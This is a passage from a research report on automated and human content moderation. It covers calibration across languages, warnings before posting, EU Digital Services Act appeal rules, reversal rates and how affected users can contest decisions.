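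The best evidence on separate corrections concerns languages, though it comes from tasks other than moderation. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave open models the same quiz questions in English and in 16 African languages, including Amharic and Swahili. The models' confidence was a much worse guide to which answers were right in the African languages. A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6 per cent of the questions in those languages. Correcting the scores separately for each language cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but left the 7.6 per cent unchanged. A platform in that position would have to send more than nine in ten posts to people, and it has hardly any reviewers in many languages.

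Newer and stronger models may do better. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a more recent model on short requests in many languages, with a separate threshold for each language that kept errors to 5 per cent. The model could handle 80 per cent of requests in English and about 66 per cent in the average language.

Another option is to send posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, built a system that learns from reviewers' past decisions whom to trust with which posts. They first tried it with 20 simulated reviewers, 15 of them worse at African American English. The fairest version was right on 97 or 98 per cent of tweets in both dialect groups, compared with 83 to 85 per cent for randomly chosen reviewers. They then had 170 crowdworkers label 1,471 real tweets:

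| Share judged correctly | African American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier and crowdworkers, chosen by the system | 83% | 87% |

The gain for African American English is small enough to be due to chance, and the versions designed for fairness did no better. The system needed about 60 workers per tweet before a limited panel matched the classifier, which would be too expensive for platforms. The researchers suspect that they had too few past decisions from each worker to learn each worker's strengths.

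The answer key is another weakness, because it came from the collection of tweets whose labels had led a classifier to flag 46 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English in tests by Sap and colleagues. A worker who understood the dialect better than the original labellers would have counted as less accurate. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) instead uses some prior knowledge of which reviewers know which dialect. With 40 simulated reviewers, only two of them known to be suited to each dialect, it reached 88 per cent on African American English and 72 per cent on other tweets. Routing by dialect is therefore promising in simulation, but it remains unproven with real reviewers.

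Platforms could also rank posts by likely harm instead of by views alone. Meta already considers severity, and *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating review queues at scale, describes queues divided by severity, with a formula for ranking the posts in each. To protect people from targeted abuse, a platform could reserve some reviewers for threats and harassment, even if few people see the posts, and others for disputed removals. None of the queueing studies measured how its ranking affected particular groups, so the effect of reserving reviewers can only be inferred for now.

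Random audits of confident decisions can detect overconfidence, the one failure that escalation misses. In the earlier example, the model reported 0.9 on 10,000 posts and was right on 70 per cent. If people check 100 of those posts at random, they will find about 30 mistakes instead of the 10 or so that a score of 0.9 implies, a difference far too large to be chance. At the prices used above, those 100 reviews cost as much as 20 mistakes. Correcting the score and reviewing all the posts would then save the equivalent of 500 mistakes.

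Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling wastes time when the queue is long. They instead pick posts by how uncertain the system's estimates are, which works if the system measures its uncertainty correctly. A random sample doesn't depend on that, and the findings on confident errors are a good reason to keep at least a small one. None of these studies tried random audits on a working platform.

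Auditors can find wrongful removals much more easily than missed abuse. They can look for wrongful removals among the removed posts, but only about 0.3 per cent of tweets in the sample by Tonneau and colleagues were hateful. At that rate, 1,000 random posts that stayed online would contain about three hateful ones. A platform looking for missed abuse should sample from posts that mention a group or reply to its members, or test the model on sentences that differ only in the group named, as Wang and Song did. Its auditors also need to know the group's speech, or they will misread the same posts as the model.

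## Do warnings before posting reduce harm without silencing the wrong people?

A threat that only its target will read can sit at the bottom of a review queue for days. A warning shown while the sender is still writing can stop the threat from being sent, without using a reviewer's time. But the model that triggers the warning may misread marginalised users' speech, so the platform repeatedly tells them that the way they talk is offensive.

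### Three ways to interrupt an author

In the best-known version, software scores a reply when its author presses the button to post it. If the score is above a threshold, the author sees a message instead of the published reply. Twitter's message showed the draft again with buttons to post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features.

Platforms also use two other kinds of prompt, which differ mainly in who sees them and what the author can do next:

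| | Who sees it | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Offence warning | Authors whose drafts score above a threshold | Post anyway, edit or delete |
| Rule reminder | Everyone who opens a discussion or joins a group | Post as usual |
| Blocking prompt | Authors whose drafts match a pattern that moderators chose | Edit until the draft passes, or give up |

An author can ignore a mistaken warning that a post may be offensive, but a prompt that wrongly blocks a permitted post keeps it offline, much as removal would. A reminder shown to everyone doesn't single anyone out.

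### The Twitter experiment

The main evidence on offence warnings comes from *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), which tested Twitter's prompt in a six-week experiment with 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the research. Users entered the experiment the first time Twitter scored one of their English replies to someone else above its threshold for offensive content. Half then saw a prompt whenever they wrote such a reply, up to twice a day, while the other half never saw one.

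To learn what the edits achieved, the researchers also compared 100 edited replies with the original drafts. Combining the two sets of results gives roughly this outcome for every 100 prompted replies:

| What the author did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Posted the draft unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it, but left it just as offensive | 13 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

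Many of the 13 ineffective edits changed nothing of substance or only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4 per cent fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. The difference is small partly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Only about two per user met all the conditions, presumably because the most prolific offenders soon reached the daily limit.

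Some of the fall came from what people wrote later. The two groups were equally likely to write a first reply that qualified for a prompt, but 4.3 per cent fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second and 12.9 per cent fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20 per cent, which does not match its own counts.) Prompted users wrote about 0.12 fewer qualifying replies each, and cancelling or toning down drafts accounts for up to another 0.33. The total is close to the measured difference of 0.40, so perhaps a quarter of the effect came from changes in later behaviour.

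Other people's replies to prompted tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9 per cent against 3.1 per cent for the unprompted group.

Users cancelled 11 per cent of drafts at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. People who wrote five or more offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much like people who wrote only one.

The total number of replies did not fall, which is good evidence that the prompt didn't silence users in general but weak evidence about any small group. Given the margin of error, a group making up 2 per cent of users could have halved its replies without a detectable change in the total.

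Figures from other companies are harder to interpret. Nextdoor (2022) reported that people who saw its reminders about unkind or racist language edited or withheld their posts over 34 per cent of the time. Nextdoor's *Our Fireworks Reminder Ran at Twice the Scale This Year* (2026) describes a prompt shown when a post about fireworks looks likely to start a quarrel. People saw it 37,283 times in summer 2026 and edited 19.5 per cent of the posts, almost the same share as in 2025. Nextdoor takes this as proof that the effect is repeatable, but it had no unprompted group for comparison, and an edit may only add an asterisk. If the edits were like Twitter's, only about 7 per cent of the posts became less offensive. The prompt also runs for only three weeks a year, so users have little time to tire of it.

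### Guidance while people write

On Reddit, the moderators of each community write the prompts. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that checks a draft against the community's own patterns as the user types. For example, one community requires every title to end in a question mark, and the tool won't accept a post until its title does. For other rules, the tool only shows a message. In 2023 the researchers randomly gave the tool to half of 97,616 people who started a post in one of 33 subreddits, and followed each person for 28 days.

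| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted about 7,000 fewer posts, yet about 1,260 more of their posts stayed up. Their posts also received more comments and upvotes. This looks better for most authors, since fixing a post in advance is better than having it removed. But the totals can't show how many of the abandoned drafts were acceptable posts that contained a listed word. An LGBTQ user's draft containing a reclaimed slur would trigger a keyword rule just as an abuser's would.

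The researchers found no difference between newcomers and regulars, but they did not compare social groups. They tested only the desktop site, in subreddits that had chosen to take part. The effects varied widely between subreddits, so a platform could at least check, without identifying individuals, whether communities for gay, Black or disabled users do worse than the rest.

Rule reminders have the most encouraging results on participation. *The Language of Approval* (2025) summarises an experiment by J. Nathan Matias on r/science, a large subreddit, in which a short comment stating the rules appeared at the top of some discussions. In those discussions, first-time commenters were about 8.4 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and newcomers' participation rose by about 70 per cent. One explanation is that clear rules reassure people who expect hostility. *Promoting Online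 Civility Through Platform Architecture* (Kim, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment on Nextdoor, which randomised whether people saw the community guidelines when they joined a new group. Members who saw them wrote fewer comments that others reported for review.

Nextdoor's Constructive Conversations Reminder, announced in 2022, falls between an offence warning and a rule reminder. A model analyses the whole thread, and if the discussion seems about to turn hostile, anyone about to comment sees tips on tone first. A dialect speaker in a calm thread gets no warning. But threads about racism are often heated, so people describing discrimination may see these tips more often than people discussing rubbish collection.

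### Telling the author or hiding the post

A platform can also leave the author alone and hide the offensive post from readers. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two experiments of this kind on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The first hid comments only after someone had reported them and cut views of offensive comments by 12 per cent. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people published them and cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent. Neither changed how often people visited, how much they wrote or how many offensive posts they created.

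This and the Twitter result together suggest that people change what they write only when they learn that something is wrong with it. The comparison is loose, because the Nextdoor experiments measured ordinary members, who rarely write anything offensive, while Twitter's measured people who had just written something offensive.

Hiding is still worthwhile for the people who would have read the abuse, but it is worse than a warning for someone whose post is misread. The second experiment hid anything that scored 0.7 or more on Perspective, a classifier known to over-flag African American English, and gave authors no chance to revise their words first or override the decision.

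### Mistaken warnings

Before the Twitter experiment, outside annotators checked 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt. Five people judged each reply, and in 95 per cent of cases most of them found it toxic. At that rate, roughly 10,600 of the nearly 213,000 prompts in the experiment were mistakes. The paper describes the annotators only as English speakers, half of them men and half women. If they misread a dialect in the same way as the model, the check counted some harmless replies as toxic.

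Twitter's *Tweeting with consideration* acknowledges that in early tests the software behind its prompts often failed to tell offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter. Adgully's *Twitter Launches Updated Promts for Offensive Comment Alerts* reports that Twitter changed the software to factor in how often two people interact, on the theory that accounts that regularly reply to each other understand each other's tone. Twitter also adjusted it to allow better for language that under-represented communities have reclaimed.

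The first change sensibly supplies missing context, because friends who use a slur among themselves will usually have replied to each other before, and Twitter can see this without knowing whether any of them is gay. It does little for a reclaimed word addressed to a stranger or to the public. How well the second change worked is unclear. Neither Katsaros and colleagues' study nor the Reddit and Nextdoor experiments compared prompts or reactions by social group. The trials show that warnings reduce offensive posts overall, but not whether they silence marginalised users more than others.

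A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken removal. If a platform wrongly removes 100 harmless posts, all 100 are lost. If it wrongly warns the users instead, and they react as Twitter's users did, 69 posts go out unchanged, 22 go out edited and 9 are never posted. But platforms often set a lower threshold for warnings than for removals because warnings seem harmless. If a platform issues more than about 11 mistaken warnings for each mistaken removal it avoids, it loses more harmless posts than it saves. That break-even number could be higher or lower, since some people will ignore a warning they know is wrong and others will worry that their account is at risk.

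The effect of repeated warnings is harder to assess. Katsaros and colleagues count the drop in later offensive replies as a success, but it would look the same if some users had stopped writing in their own dialect. Repeated warnings may teach someone to be kinder if the software correctly identifies insults, but they may teach a gay man to change how he talks if it reacts to reclaimed words. Only a breakdown by group, or at least by dialect, could separate these effects.

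Some proposals could make this problem worse. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) describes a possible tool that suggests kinder wording, which the person posting can accept with one tap. The paper lists cultural bias in ideas of civility among the risks and proposes diverse training data as the remedy. If the tool rates the English of white Americans as more polite, it could nudge everyone towards writing that way.

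*Posting Content and Comments*, a design guide from the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against hate, recommends letting users rewrite each comment only once, so that they can't keep respelling a word until it passes. It also suggests automatically suspending users who repeatedly ignore the warnings and try to trick the system. That is reasonable for someone disguising slurs, but the software would have to distinguish them from someone who keeps posting a reclaimed word because the warning is wrong. If it can't, warnings lose their main advantage, which is that users are free to ignore them.

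### Reading unsent drafts

A prompt also requires software to read something the author hasn't yet decided to publish. For *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) built a phone keyboard that checked messages for toxicity and tested it with 575 people on imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. The eight versions differed in whether the prompt appeared during typing or after the user pressed send, whether there was a 30-second delay, and how the model's result was presented. All of them reduced toxicity. The delay annoyed people, and without it, prompts during typing worked better than prompts after pressing send.

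In interviews afterwards, participants described writing angry messages they never meant to send, which the researchers call phantom messages. They disliked the idea of software monitoring these, especially in private chats, so the most effective design was also the most intrusive. A platform could keep drafts private by running the check on the user's own phone, but the model could still misread them.

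Warning people only after their message is public avoids the privacy problem. Au-Yeung registered a trial, *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, to run from September 2025 to February 2026, in which some people who send a toxic message on a collaboration platform get a reminder and others don't. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talk with Reddit users about their toxic comments and explain why the comments were inappropriate. Some of the chatbots' instructions concern comments that moderators had removed and software had flagged as toxic. Requiring both should spare people whose comments only the software misread, but not people whose comments the moderators misread too. The disadvantage of waiting is that the target may already have seen the message.

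### What hostile users could do with a warning

In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) examined how such a keyboard could go wrong. They ran four online workshops in late 2021 and early 2022 with 18 people: five researchers in human-computer interaction, four experts on online hate and cyberbullying, five volunteer moderators, and four people who had sent harmful messages they later regretted. Each group discussed toxic messages and then designed an imaginary keyboard that would respond to them.

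Participants expected unequal treatment. One expert pointed out that "bitch" means something different to a friend than to a stranger, and moderators wanted LGBTQ forums to be able to use toxic-sounding humour to build solidarity. Another expert objected to software that treats "men are trash" and "women are trash" alike, because only the second has centuries of misogyny behind it. Many platforms forbid attacks on any gender, so this objection applies to their rules as much as to the software. The researchers also worry about "algorithmic conformity", in which people gradually adjust their speech to what the model rates as good. They point out that this is the intended effect on abusers but harms marginalised users.

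The moderators imagined several ways people could abuse the system. Someone who wants to be hateful might take a high toxicity score as confirmation, or send a screenshot of it to friends who compete for the highest. Others might reword a post until the warning disappears, which would also help them avoid removal if the platform uses the same model to remove posts. If users could report mistaken warnings, organised groups could train the system to treat their insults as harmless. A warning might also make an insult hurt more, since a target who knows that the sender saw one will conclude that the insult was deliberate.

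The researchers recommend showing only whether a message is a problem, without a percentage, and calling it "inappropriate" instead of "toxic". Vaguer warnings give abusers less feedback to exploit, but they also give users whose messages were misjudged less to contest. Letting each community train its own version of the model has a similar drawback, because it would help an LGBTQ forum and a racist one equally.

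Participants thought a warning would work best on people who don't realise that a phrase is hurtful and on people who lash out when upset. They expected it to work less well on people who are abusive for fun or to impress an audience, and least well on organised campaigners, who might enjoy the warning or not install the keyboard. The Twitter results fit the more optimistic of these expectations, but frequent offenders reacted normally to their first prompt, which suggests that some of them can be persuaded.

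These are informed guesses about an imaginary product. No one attended the workshops as a determined harasser or a target of abuse, and nobody measured how often any of these tricks occurs. ADL quotes an executive at OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, as saying that users did try to trick its prompts, but less than the company had feared. Reddit's experiment may show the same behaviour. Among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7 per cent more from those with guidance, perhaps because the tool had shown some of them which words to avoid. That comparison is imperfect, since guidance also affects who submits a post.

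### How much work is left for reviewers

On Reddit, guidance reduced the number of automated removals and user reports that moderators have to look through. Automod removed 34.9 per cent fewer posts and comments by users who received guidance, and other users reported their posts 9.4 per cent less often. The number of posts that moderators removed themselves did not change significantly.

The Twitter experiment did not measure reviewers' workload, but the effect can be roughly estimated. Prompted users posted an average of 0.4 fewer offensive replies each, which across about 109,500 users comes to roughly 44,000 fewer in six weeks. Many of those replies would have broken no rule or attracted no report, and more than nine in ten offensive replies were still posted. Prompts would therefore probably reduce a platform's review workload only modestly, and the remaining queue is likely to include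 a higher proportion of deliberate abuse.

Warnings may help targets more than the saving suggests. If the author cancels a reply, the target never sees it, whereas a reviewer usually acts after the target has read a harmful reply. This applies equally to replies and posts, however many people would have read them.

Warnings depend on what the model can recognise, so stereotypes and coded insults without slurs will often pass without one. People posting them may take the absence of a warning as approval. The model also scores one draft at a time, while the harm in organised abuse often comes from the number of messages. One moderator in the workshops described hundreds of people each sending three messages a month to the same woman. Every message could score below the threshold, so that no sender ever saw a warning. If the same people report her account instead of writing to her, no warning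 appears because there is no draft to score.

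## When should a person, not a machine, have the last word?

A pre-publication warning lets the author make the final decision about posting. Once a platform has removed a post, the author can only appeal, and the platform decides whether a person or a machine reviews it again.

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should hang for their part in it. A news outlet shared the speech on Facebook, and *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Specialists decided to leave it up, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed. They presumably saw that the politician was making a political point, since he included himself among those to be hanged. Both the software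 and one of the first two reviewers had missed this, so a person's verdict isn't automatically better.

### What a person can add

Human reviewers can judge an appeal independently of the model that made the first decision. A model that misread the Pride clip once may well misread it again, whereas a reviewer who knows how the community talks is less likely to make the same mistake. Models also do worse on posts unlike those they learned from, and appeals probably contain many such posts. The usual argument for human appeals is that a person can consider context, such as the poster's explanation that he and his friends are gay and use the word among themselves. That argument isn't enough on its own, because an LLM moderator can read the explanation too.

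According to Vargas Penagos, the European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Services Act linked heavier reliance on automation during the Covid-19 pandemic to more wrongful removals and more appeals. Moderation software in 2020 was much weaker than today's LLMs, so the same change might do less damage now.

A person can also take responsibility for a decision and give reasons for it. UNESCO holds that AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman are more sceptical in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They agree that people can correct errors and help users understand decisions. But European law already makes the company answerable for its moderation, and they don't believe that having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a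 post serves the user's dignity.

The human rights argument is that freedom of expression includes a fair appeal. The European Court of Human Rights has held that this freedom has a procedural side, so people need a proper way to defend their speech as well as laws that permit it. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression has called for human review partly because software struggles with cultural differences and can learn prejudice from its data. That reason weakens as models improve, but the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on their accuracy.

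The Court's definition of discrimination may be the most useful part for marginalised users. It covers treating similar people differently without good reason, and also treating people alike when their situations differ significantly. Under this definition, removing a slur regardless of who uses it could discriminate against gay men who use the word among friends. Vargas Penagos concludes that reviewers on appeals need expertise in discrimination and the authority to reverse biased decisions.

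### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these arguments legal requirements. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, cuts off their payments or suspends their accounts. The statement must identify the rule, the facts relied on and the ways to challenge the decision, and disclose whether software found the post or helped decide what to do with it.

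The duty to notify users covers demotion, so a platform in the EU may no longer shadowban most users without telling them. The exceptions are users who post deceptive mass advertising and users whose contact details the platform doesn't have.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from this article, but not from Article 17.

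People who report content as illegal can also complain when the platform leaves it up. That helps the target of an illegal threat, but also hostile users who report the Pride clip as illegal hate speech and can demand a second review if the first reviewer clears it. Someone who reports an insult that breaks only the platform's own rules may have no such right, because the Act's notices concern illegal content.

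A user who loses the complaint can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can't impose its decision on the platform.

Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, also gives users a point of contact that must not rely solely on automated tools. For someone locked out of an account, reaching a person who can find their case may matter as much as making a formal complaint.

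Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and requires platforms to report how many complaint decisions they reversed. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down accuracy and the number of human reviewers by official language of the member states. The tiny numbers of Maltese and Latvian reviewers come from these reports. The breakdown doesn't have to include Arabic, however many people in the EU speak it, because it isn't an official language of any member state. Neither article requires error rates by social group.

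Other EU laws give people a larger role for some kinds of content, as Vargas Penagos explains:

| What the platform acts against | What the law adds |
|---|---|
| Posts that allegedly infringe copyright | A person must review a disputed removal |
| Suspected terrorist content found by software | Safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification |
| Posts by news organisations on very large platforms | Reasons before the restriction, and normally 24 hours to respond |

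A user who loses a parody to a copyright claim therefore has a clearer right to a human reviewer than a user who loses the Pride clip to a hate speech rule. Someone who documents attacks on a minority but does not work for a news organisation also gets no chance to respond before the platform acts. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because its human oversight rules cover high-risk systems and content moderation is not on its list of these.

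No amendment to these parts of the Digital Services Act appears imminent. A March 2026 correction affects only the German version (Council of the European Union, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several EU digital laws, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but not the Digital Services Act (MediaLaws, *digital omnibus legislative tracker*, 2026). In June, a draft by two European Parliament committees largely kept the GDPR safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

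The European Commission has just begun a larger review. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, published on 4 December 2026, invites comments on matters including complaint systems and out-of-court settlement. The Commission aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027.

### Must a person read every complaint?

Griffin and Stallman argue that Article 20 does not require a person to read every complaint. The preamble refers to complaint-handling "systems" that are subject to human review, and staff can supervise a system without reading each complaint. A stricter reading is that the article itself refers to decisions, and a decision no person has looked at seems to rest solely on automated means. Vargas Penagos thinks the wording allows many arrangements, from trained moderators to something like the Oversight Board, but insists that people who merely approve the software's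 decisions aren't an adequate safeguard.

The GDPR also leaves the question open. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have significant effects, and Vargas Penagos thinks this includes content moderation. In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision when it plays a determining role in what happens next. By analogy, a moderation decision is still automated if the reviewer always accepts the software's verdict. But the GDPR permits automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Vargas Penagos reads the Digital Services Act as giving that authorisation. On this reading, users have no general right to human review of every removal, which is less protection than Singhal and colleagues describe.

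Griffin and Stallman also raise a practical objection, citing a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. If users appealed 1 per cent of the comment removals and each appeal took 30 seconds, about 200 full-time reviewers could handle them. If each took ten minutes, YouTube would need about 4,000. The objection is therefore much stronger against careful review than against a quick check, but a quick check may achieve little because moderators already work under demanding quotas and tend to defer to software.

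Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid team of experts who study representative samples of decisions and use their findings to correct the system. Such a team could fix the cause of a mistake, but a representative sample would contain few posts by a small group, so the team would have to sample more heavily from posts that the software is likely to misread, such as those with reclaimed slurs. A user whose complaint no person has read may also remain wrongly punished until the team finds the mistake.

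They make an exception for the loss of a whole account, which can cut someone off from their income and contacts. In most such cases they want the user to be able to reach a human representative who can discuss the decision, and Meta has promised to keep people on appeals of this kind. Misread slurs and descriptions of racism deserve similar treatment, even when only one post is at stake, because software handles them worst. Human review would add little for copies of known spam.

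### What a reversal rate shows

Reversal rates, such as those Facebook publishes by language, are only a rough guide to how often the software is wrong, because they depend heavily on who appeals and how carefully people review the appeals.

In an invented example, users appeal 1,000 removals, of which 300 were wrong. A careful reviewer who misjudges one post in ten restores 270 of the 300, along with 70 posts that broke the rules, for a reversal rate of 34 per cent. A hurried reviewer accepts the software's decision without checking in four cases out of five and judges the rest as accurately as the careful reviewer. This reviewer restores only 54 wrongly removed posts and 14 that broke the rules, a reversal rate of about 7 per cent. The lower rate makes the software look far more accurate, although its decisions are the same and 246 wrongly removed posts stay down.

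Differences in who appeals can distort the figures as well. In the next invented example, the software treats two groups equally and the reviewers never err:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong removals that users appeal | 40 | 10 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 60 | 10 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 40% | 50% |
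| Reversals as a share of removals | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong removals left in place | 60 | 90 |

The software looks four times as accurate for the minority when reversals are counted as a share of removals, but slightly less accurate when they are counted as a share of appeals. Neither measure shows that the error rate is 10 per cent for both groups, or that the minority is left with more uncorrected mistakes. To find that out, a platform would have to review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

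A reversal rate can still help a platform notice new errors. If reviewers suddenly start restoring many posts that contain the same word, the software has probably begun to misread it. A rate close to zero is harder to interpret, so a platform could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to their queue.

### Do users care who decides?

Research on whether people consider human decisions fairer has given mixed results. Shim and Jhaver (2024) summarise several earlier studies in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*. One of these, by Pan and colleagues, found that people regarded decisions by a panel of human experts as more legitimate than those by paid platform reviewers or algorithms. Shim and Jhaver say only that juries of users may make review seem fairer. Other studies found that identifying the moderator as a human or an AI made no significant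 difference to perceived fairness or trust.

Shim and Jhaver's own experiment also found that people rated the reporting process about the same whether or not they were told a human would review their report. It asked 2,936 American adults to choose one of seven rule-breaking posts and report it through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Some were then told that human moderators would review the report, some that an automated moderator would, and some got only a thank-you. On a scale from 1 to 7, those told a human would review it rated how fully they could express their objections at 5.26 on average, compared with 5.32 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of consistency and transparency were just as close.

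The form's features mattered more. Giving people a box to explain their objection in their own words raised the rating for expression from 4.94 to 5.67. Showing them the platform's guidelines raised the rating for transparency from 5.15 to as much as 5.44. In written comments, 61 people asked for human reviewers and 24 for AI, so even those who felt strongly enough to mention it were divided.

These results are weak evidence about appeals by marginalised users. The participants came from a general survey panel, and the experiment compared versions of the form, not social groups. Participants reported other people's posts, most of which were plainly abusive or dangerous, and never learned the outcome. Someone who has just lost an account has far more at stake. Shim and Jhaver cite earlier research in which people preferred to send their appeals to human moderators, whom they expected to show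 more empathy.

Perceived legitimacy is also a poor substitute for accuracy. A platform could make users feel better by calling a hurried contractor an expert, without correcting any wrong decisions. The text box is a safer improvement, provided a person or a capable system takes account of what users write in it.

### Letting users change the system

Even a successful appeal may correct only one mistake. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software went on suspending others until the community took its case to the press. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes this case. Contestability means designing a system so that users can "understand, construct, shape and challenge" its predictions. This lets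 users help change how the system decides, whereas an ordinary appeal asks it to reconsider one result.

Vaccaro and colleagues ran nine online workshops in June 2020 on how users might challenge moderation decisions. The 33 participants were Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, LGBTQ people, and artists, whose work platforms often remove as nudity. About two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. Each workshop began with a real case. Participants then graded the platform, compared ways of challenging its decisions and designed their own.

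They compared four approaches:

| Approach | How the user makes a case |
|---|---|
| Existing system | Clicks "request review" and waits for an email |
| Structured form | Answers questions about the facts that the platform considers |
| Community forum | Discusses the platform's approach with other users |
| Professional agent | Has someone argue on their behalf |

For the Pride clip, a structured form could ask whether the speaker was using the word about himself or his friends, which would help a user who didn't know that this matters. A forum could help users challenge the rule itself, though a hostile majority could dominate the forum. An agent would help people who find it hard to write an appeal, but somebody would have to pay for the agent.

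Twenty of the 33 participants said they would judge a platform by its inclusivity, or something close to it, 19 by its competence and 14 by how well it communicates. One participant complained that Instagram tells people they have broken a rule without saying which one or how to avoid breaking it again, a problem Article 17 now addresses in the EU. The participants' own designs tended to give affected groups more representation, improve communication and treat users with more compassion.

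Unlike the reporting experiment, these workshops deliberately recruited from groups that moderation had harmed. But the workshops were small, the participants were self-selected, none identified as non-binary, and the opening cases probably encouraged people to mention inclusivity. Nobody built the designs, so the workshops show what affected users want but not whether it would reduce mistakes.

A platform could combine contestability with the expert review that Griffin and Stallman propose. When a reviewer restores the Pride clip, the platform would record why, correct the training label or the written policy, and search for similar clips it had removed. It could then restore those clips, even if their owners never appealed. Article 20 requires the platform to reverse only the decision that the user complained about. Hostile users could flood such a system with false complaints, a kind of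 coordinated misuse that Griffin and Stallman warn about, so experts should check a change before it affects other people's posts.

### The work of appealing

Until platforms do this, most of the work falls on people the system has already wronged. In one of the workshop cases, a man shouted a racist insult at Francie Latour's two young sons in a grocery shop. She repeated his words on Facebook to describe the incident, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, when only two friends had replied. A successful appeal a week later would have restored the post, but she needed support that evening.

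An appeal also requires the user to supply an argument. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must reverse its decision when the complaint contains sufficient grounds. To give those grounds, the man with the Pride clip may have to tell a company that he is gay. Someone appealing in a second language may lack the words to explain a joke or a slur to a stranger, and an out-of-court body need only work in one official EU language. Even in Shim and Jhaver's simple test, people given a text box rated the form slightly more demanding than those without one, at 3.86 against 3.66 out of 7.

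Platforms could reduce this burden by accepting complaints in any language, translating them with an LLM, and letting people record an explanation instead of writing it. They could also let users say that a word was reclaimed without having to disclose their sexuality or race, though some abusers would claim this falsely.

The Online Identity Help Center, a website that Haimson and other researchers built for marginalised social media users, summarises platforms' rules, explains users' rights and gives instructions for appealing. This makes it easier to find the relevant rule and the right form, but the user still has to make the case. In the EU, Article 86 of the Digital Services Act lets users authorise a qualifying non-profit to exercise their complaint rights for them. An LGBTQ association could then handle the appeal over the Pride clip, and would notice if many of its members had lost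 posts over the same word.

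## What can moderators and affected users decide together?

An appeal gives the man with the Pride clip a say in one decision, after the platform has made it. Users can also have a say earlier, in writing the rules, choosing the moderators or judging a disputed post. The table lists the main arrangements, starting with the one that gives users the least power.

| Arrangement | What users supply | What moderators do with it | Who decides |
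|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on rules | Opinions and suggested wording | Weigh them when revising the rules | The platform or the volunteer moderators |
| Trusted reporting | Reports from people the moderators already trust | Act on them quickly or pass them on | The moderators who receive the report |
| User jury | Votes on individual posts | Choose the cases and carry out the verdicts | The jurors, under rules they didn't write |
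| Moderators from the community | Time and knowledge of the group | (They are the moderators) | Those moderators, within the platform's rules |
| Collective governance | Proposals and votes on the rules | Apply what the members adopt | The members |

### Consultation and trusted reports

Moderators can consult users simply by posting to ask for their opinions. The moderators of r/FTM, a subreddit for transgender men and transmasculine people, often do this before a major change to the guidelines (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022, *(In)visible moderation*).

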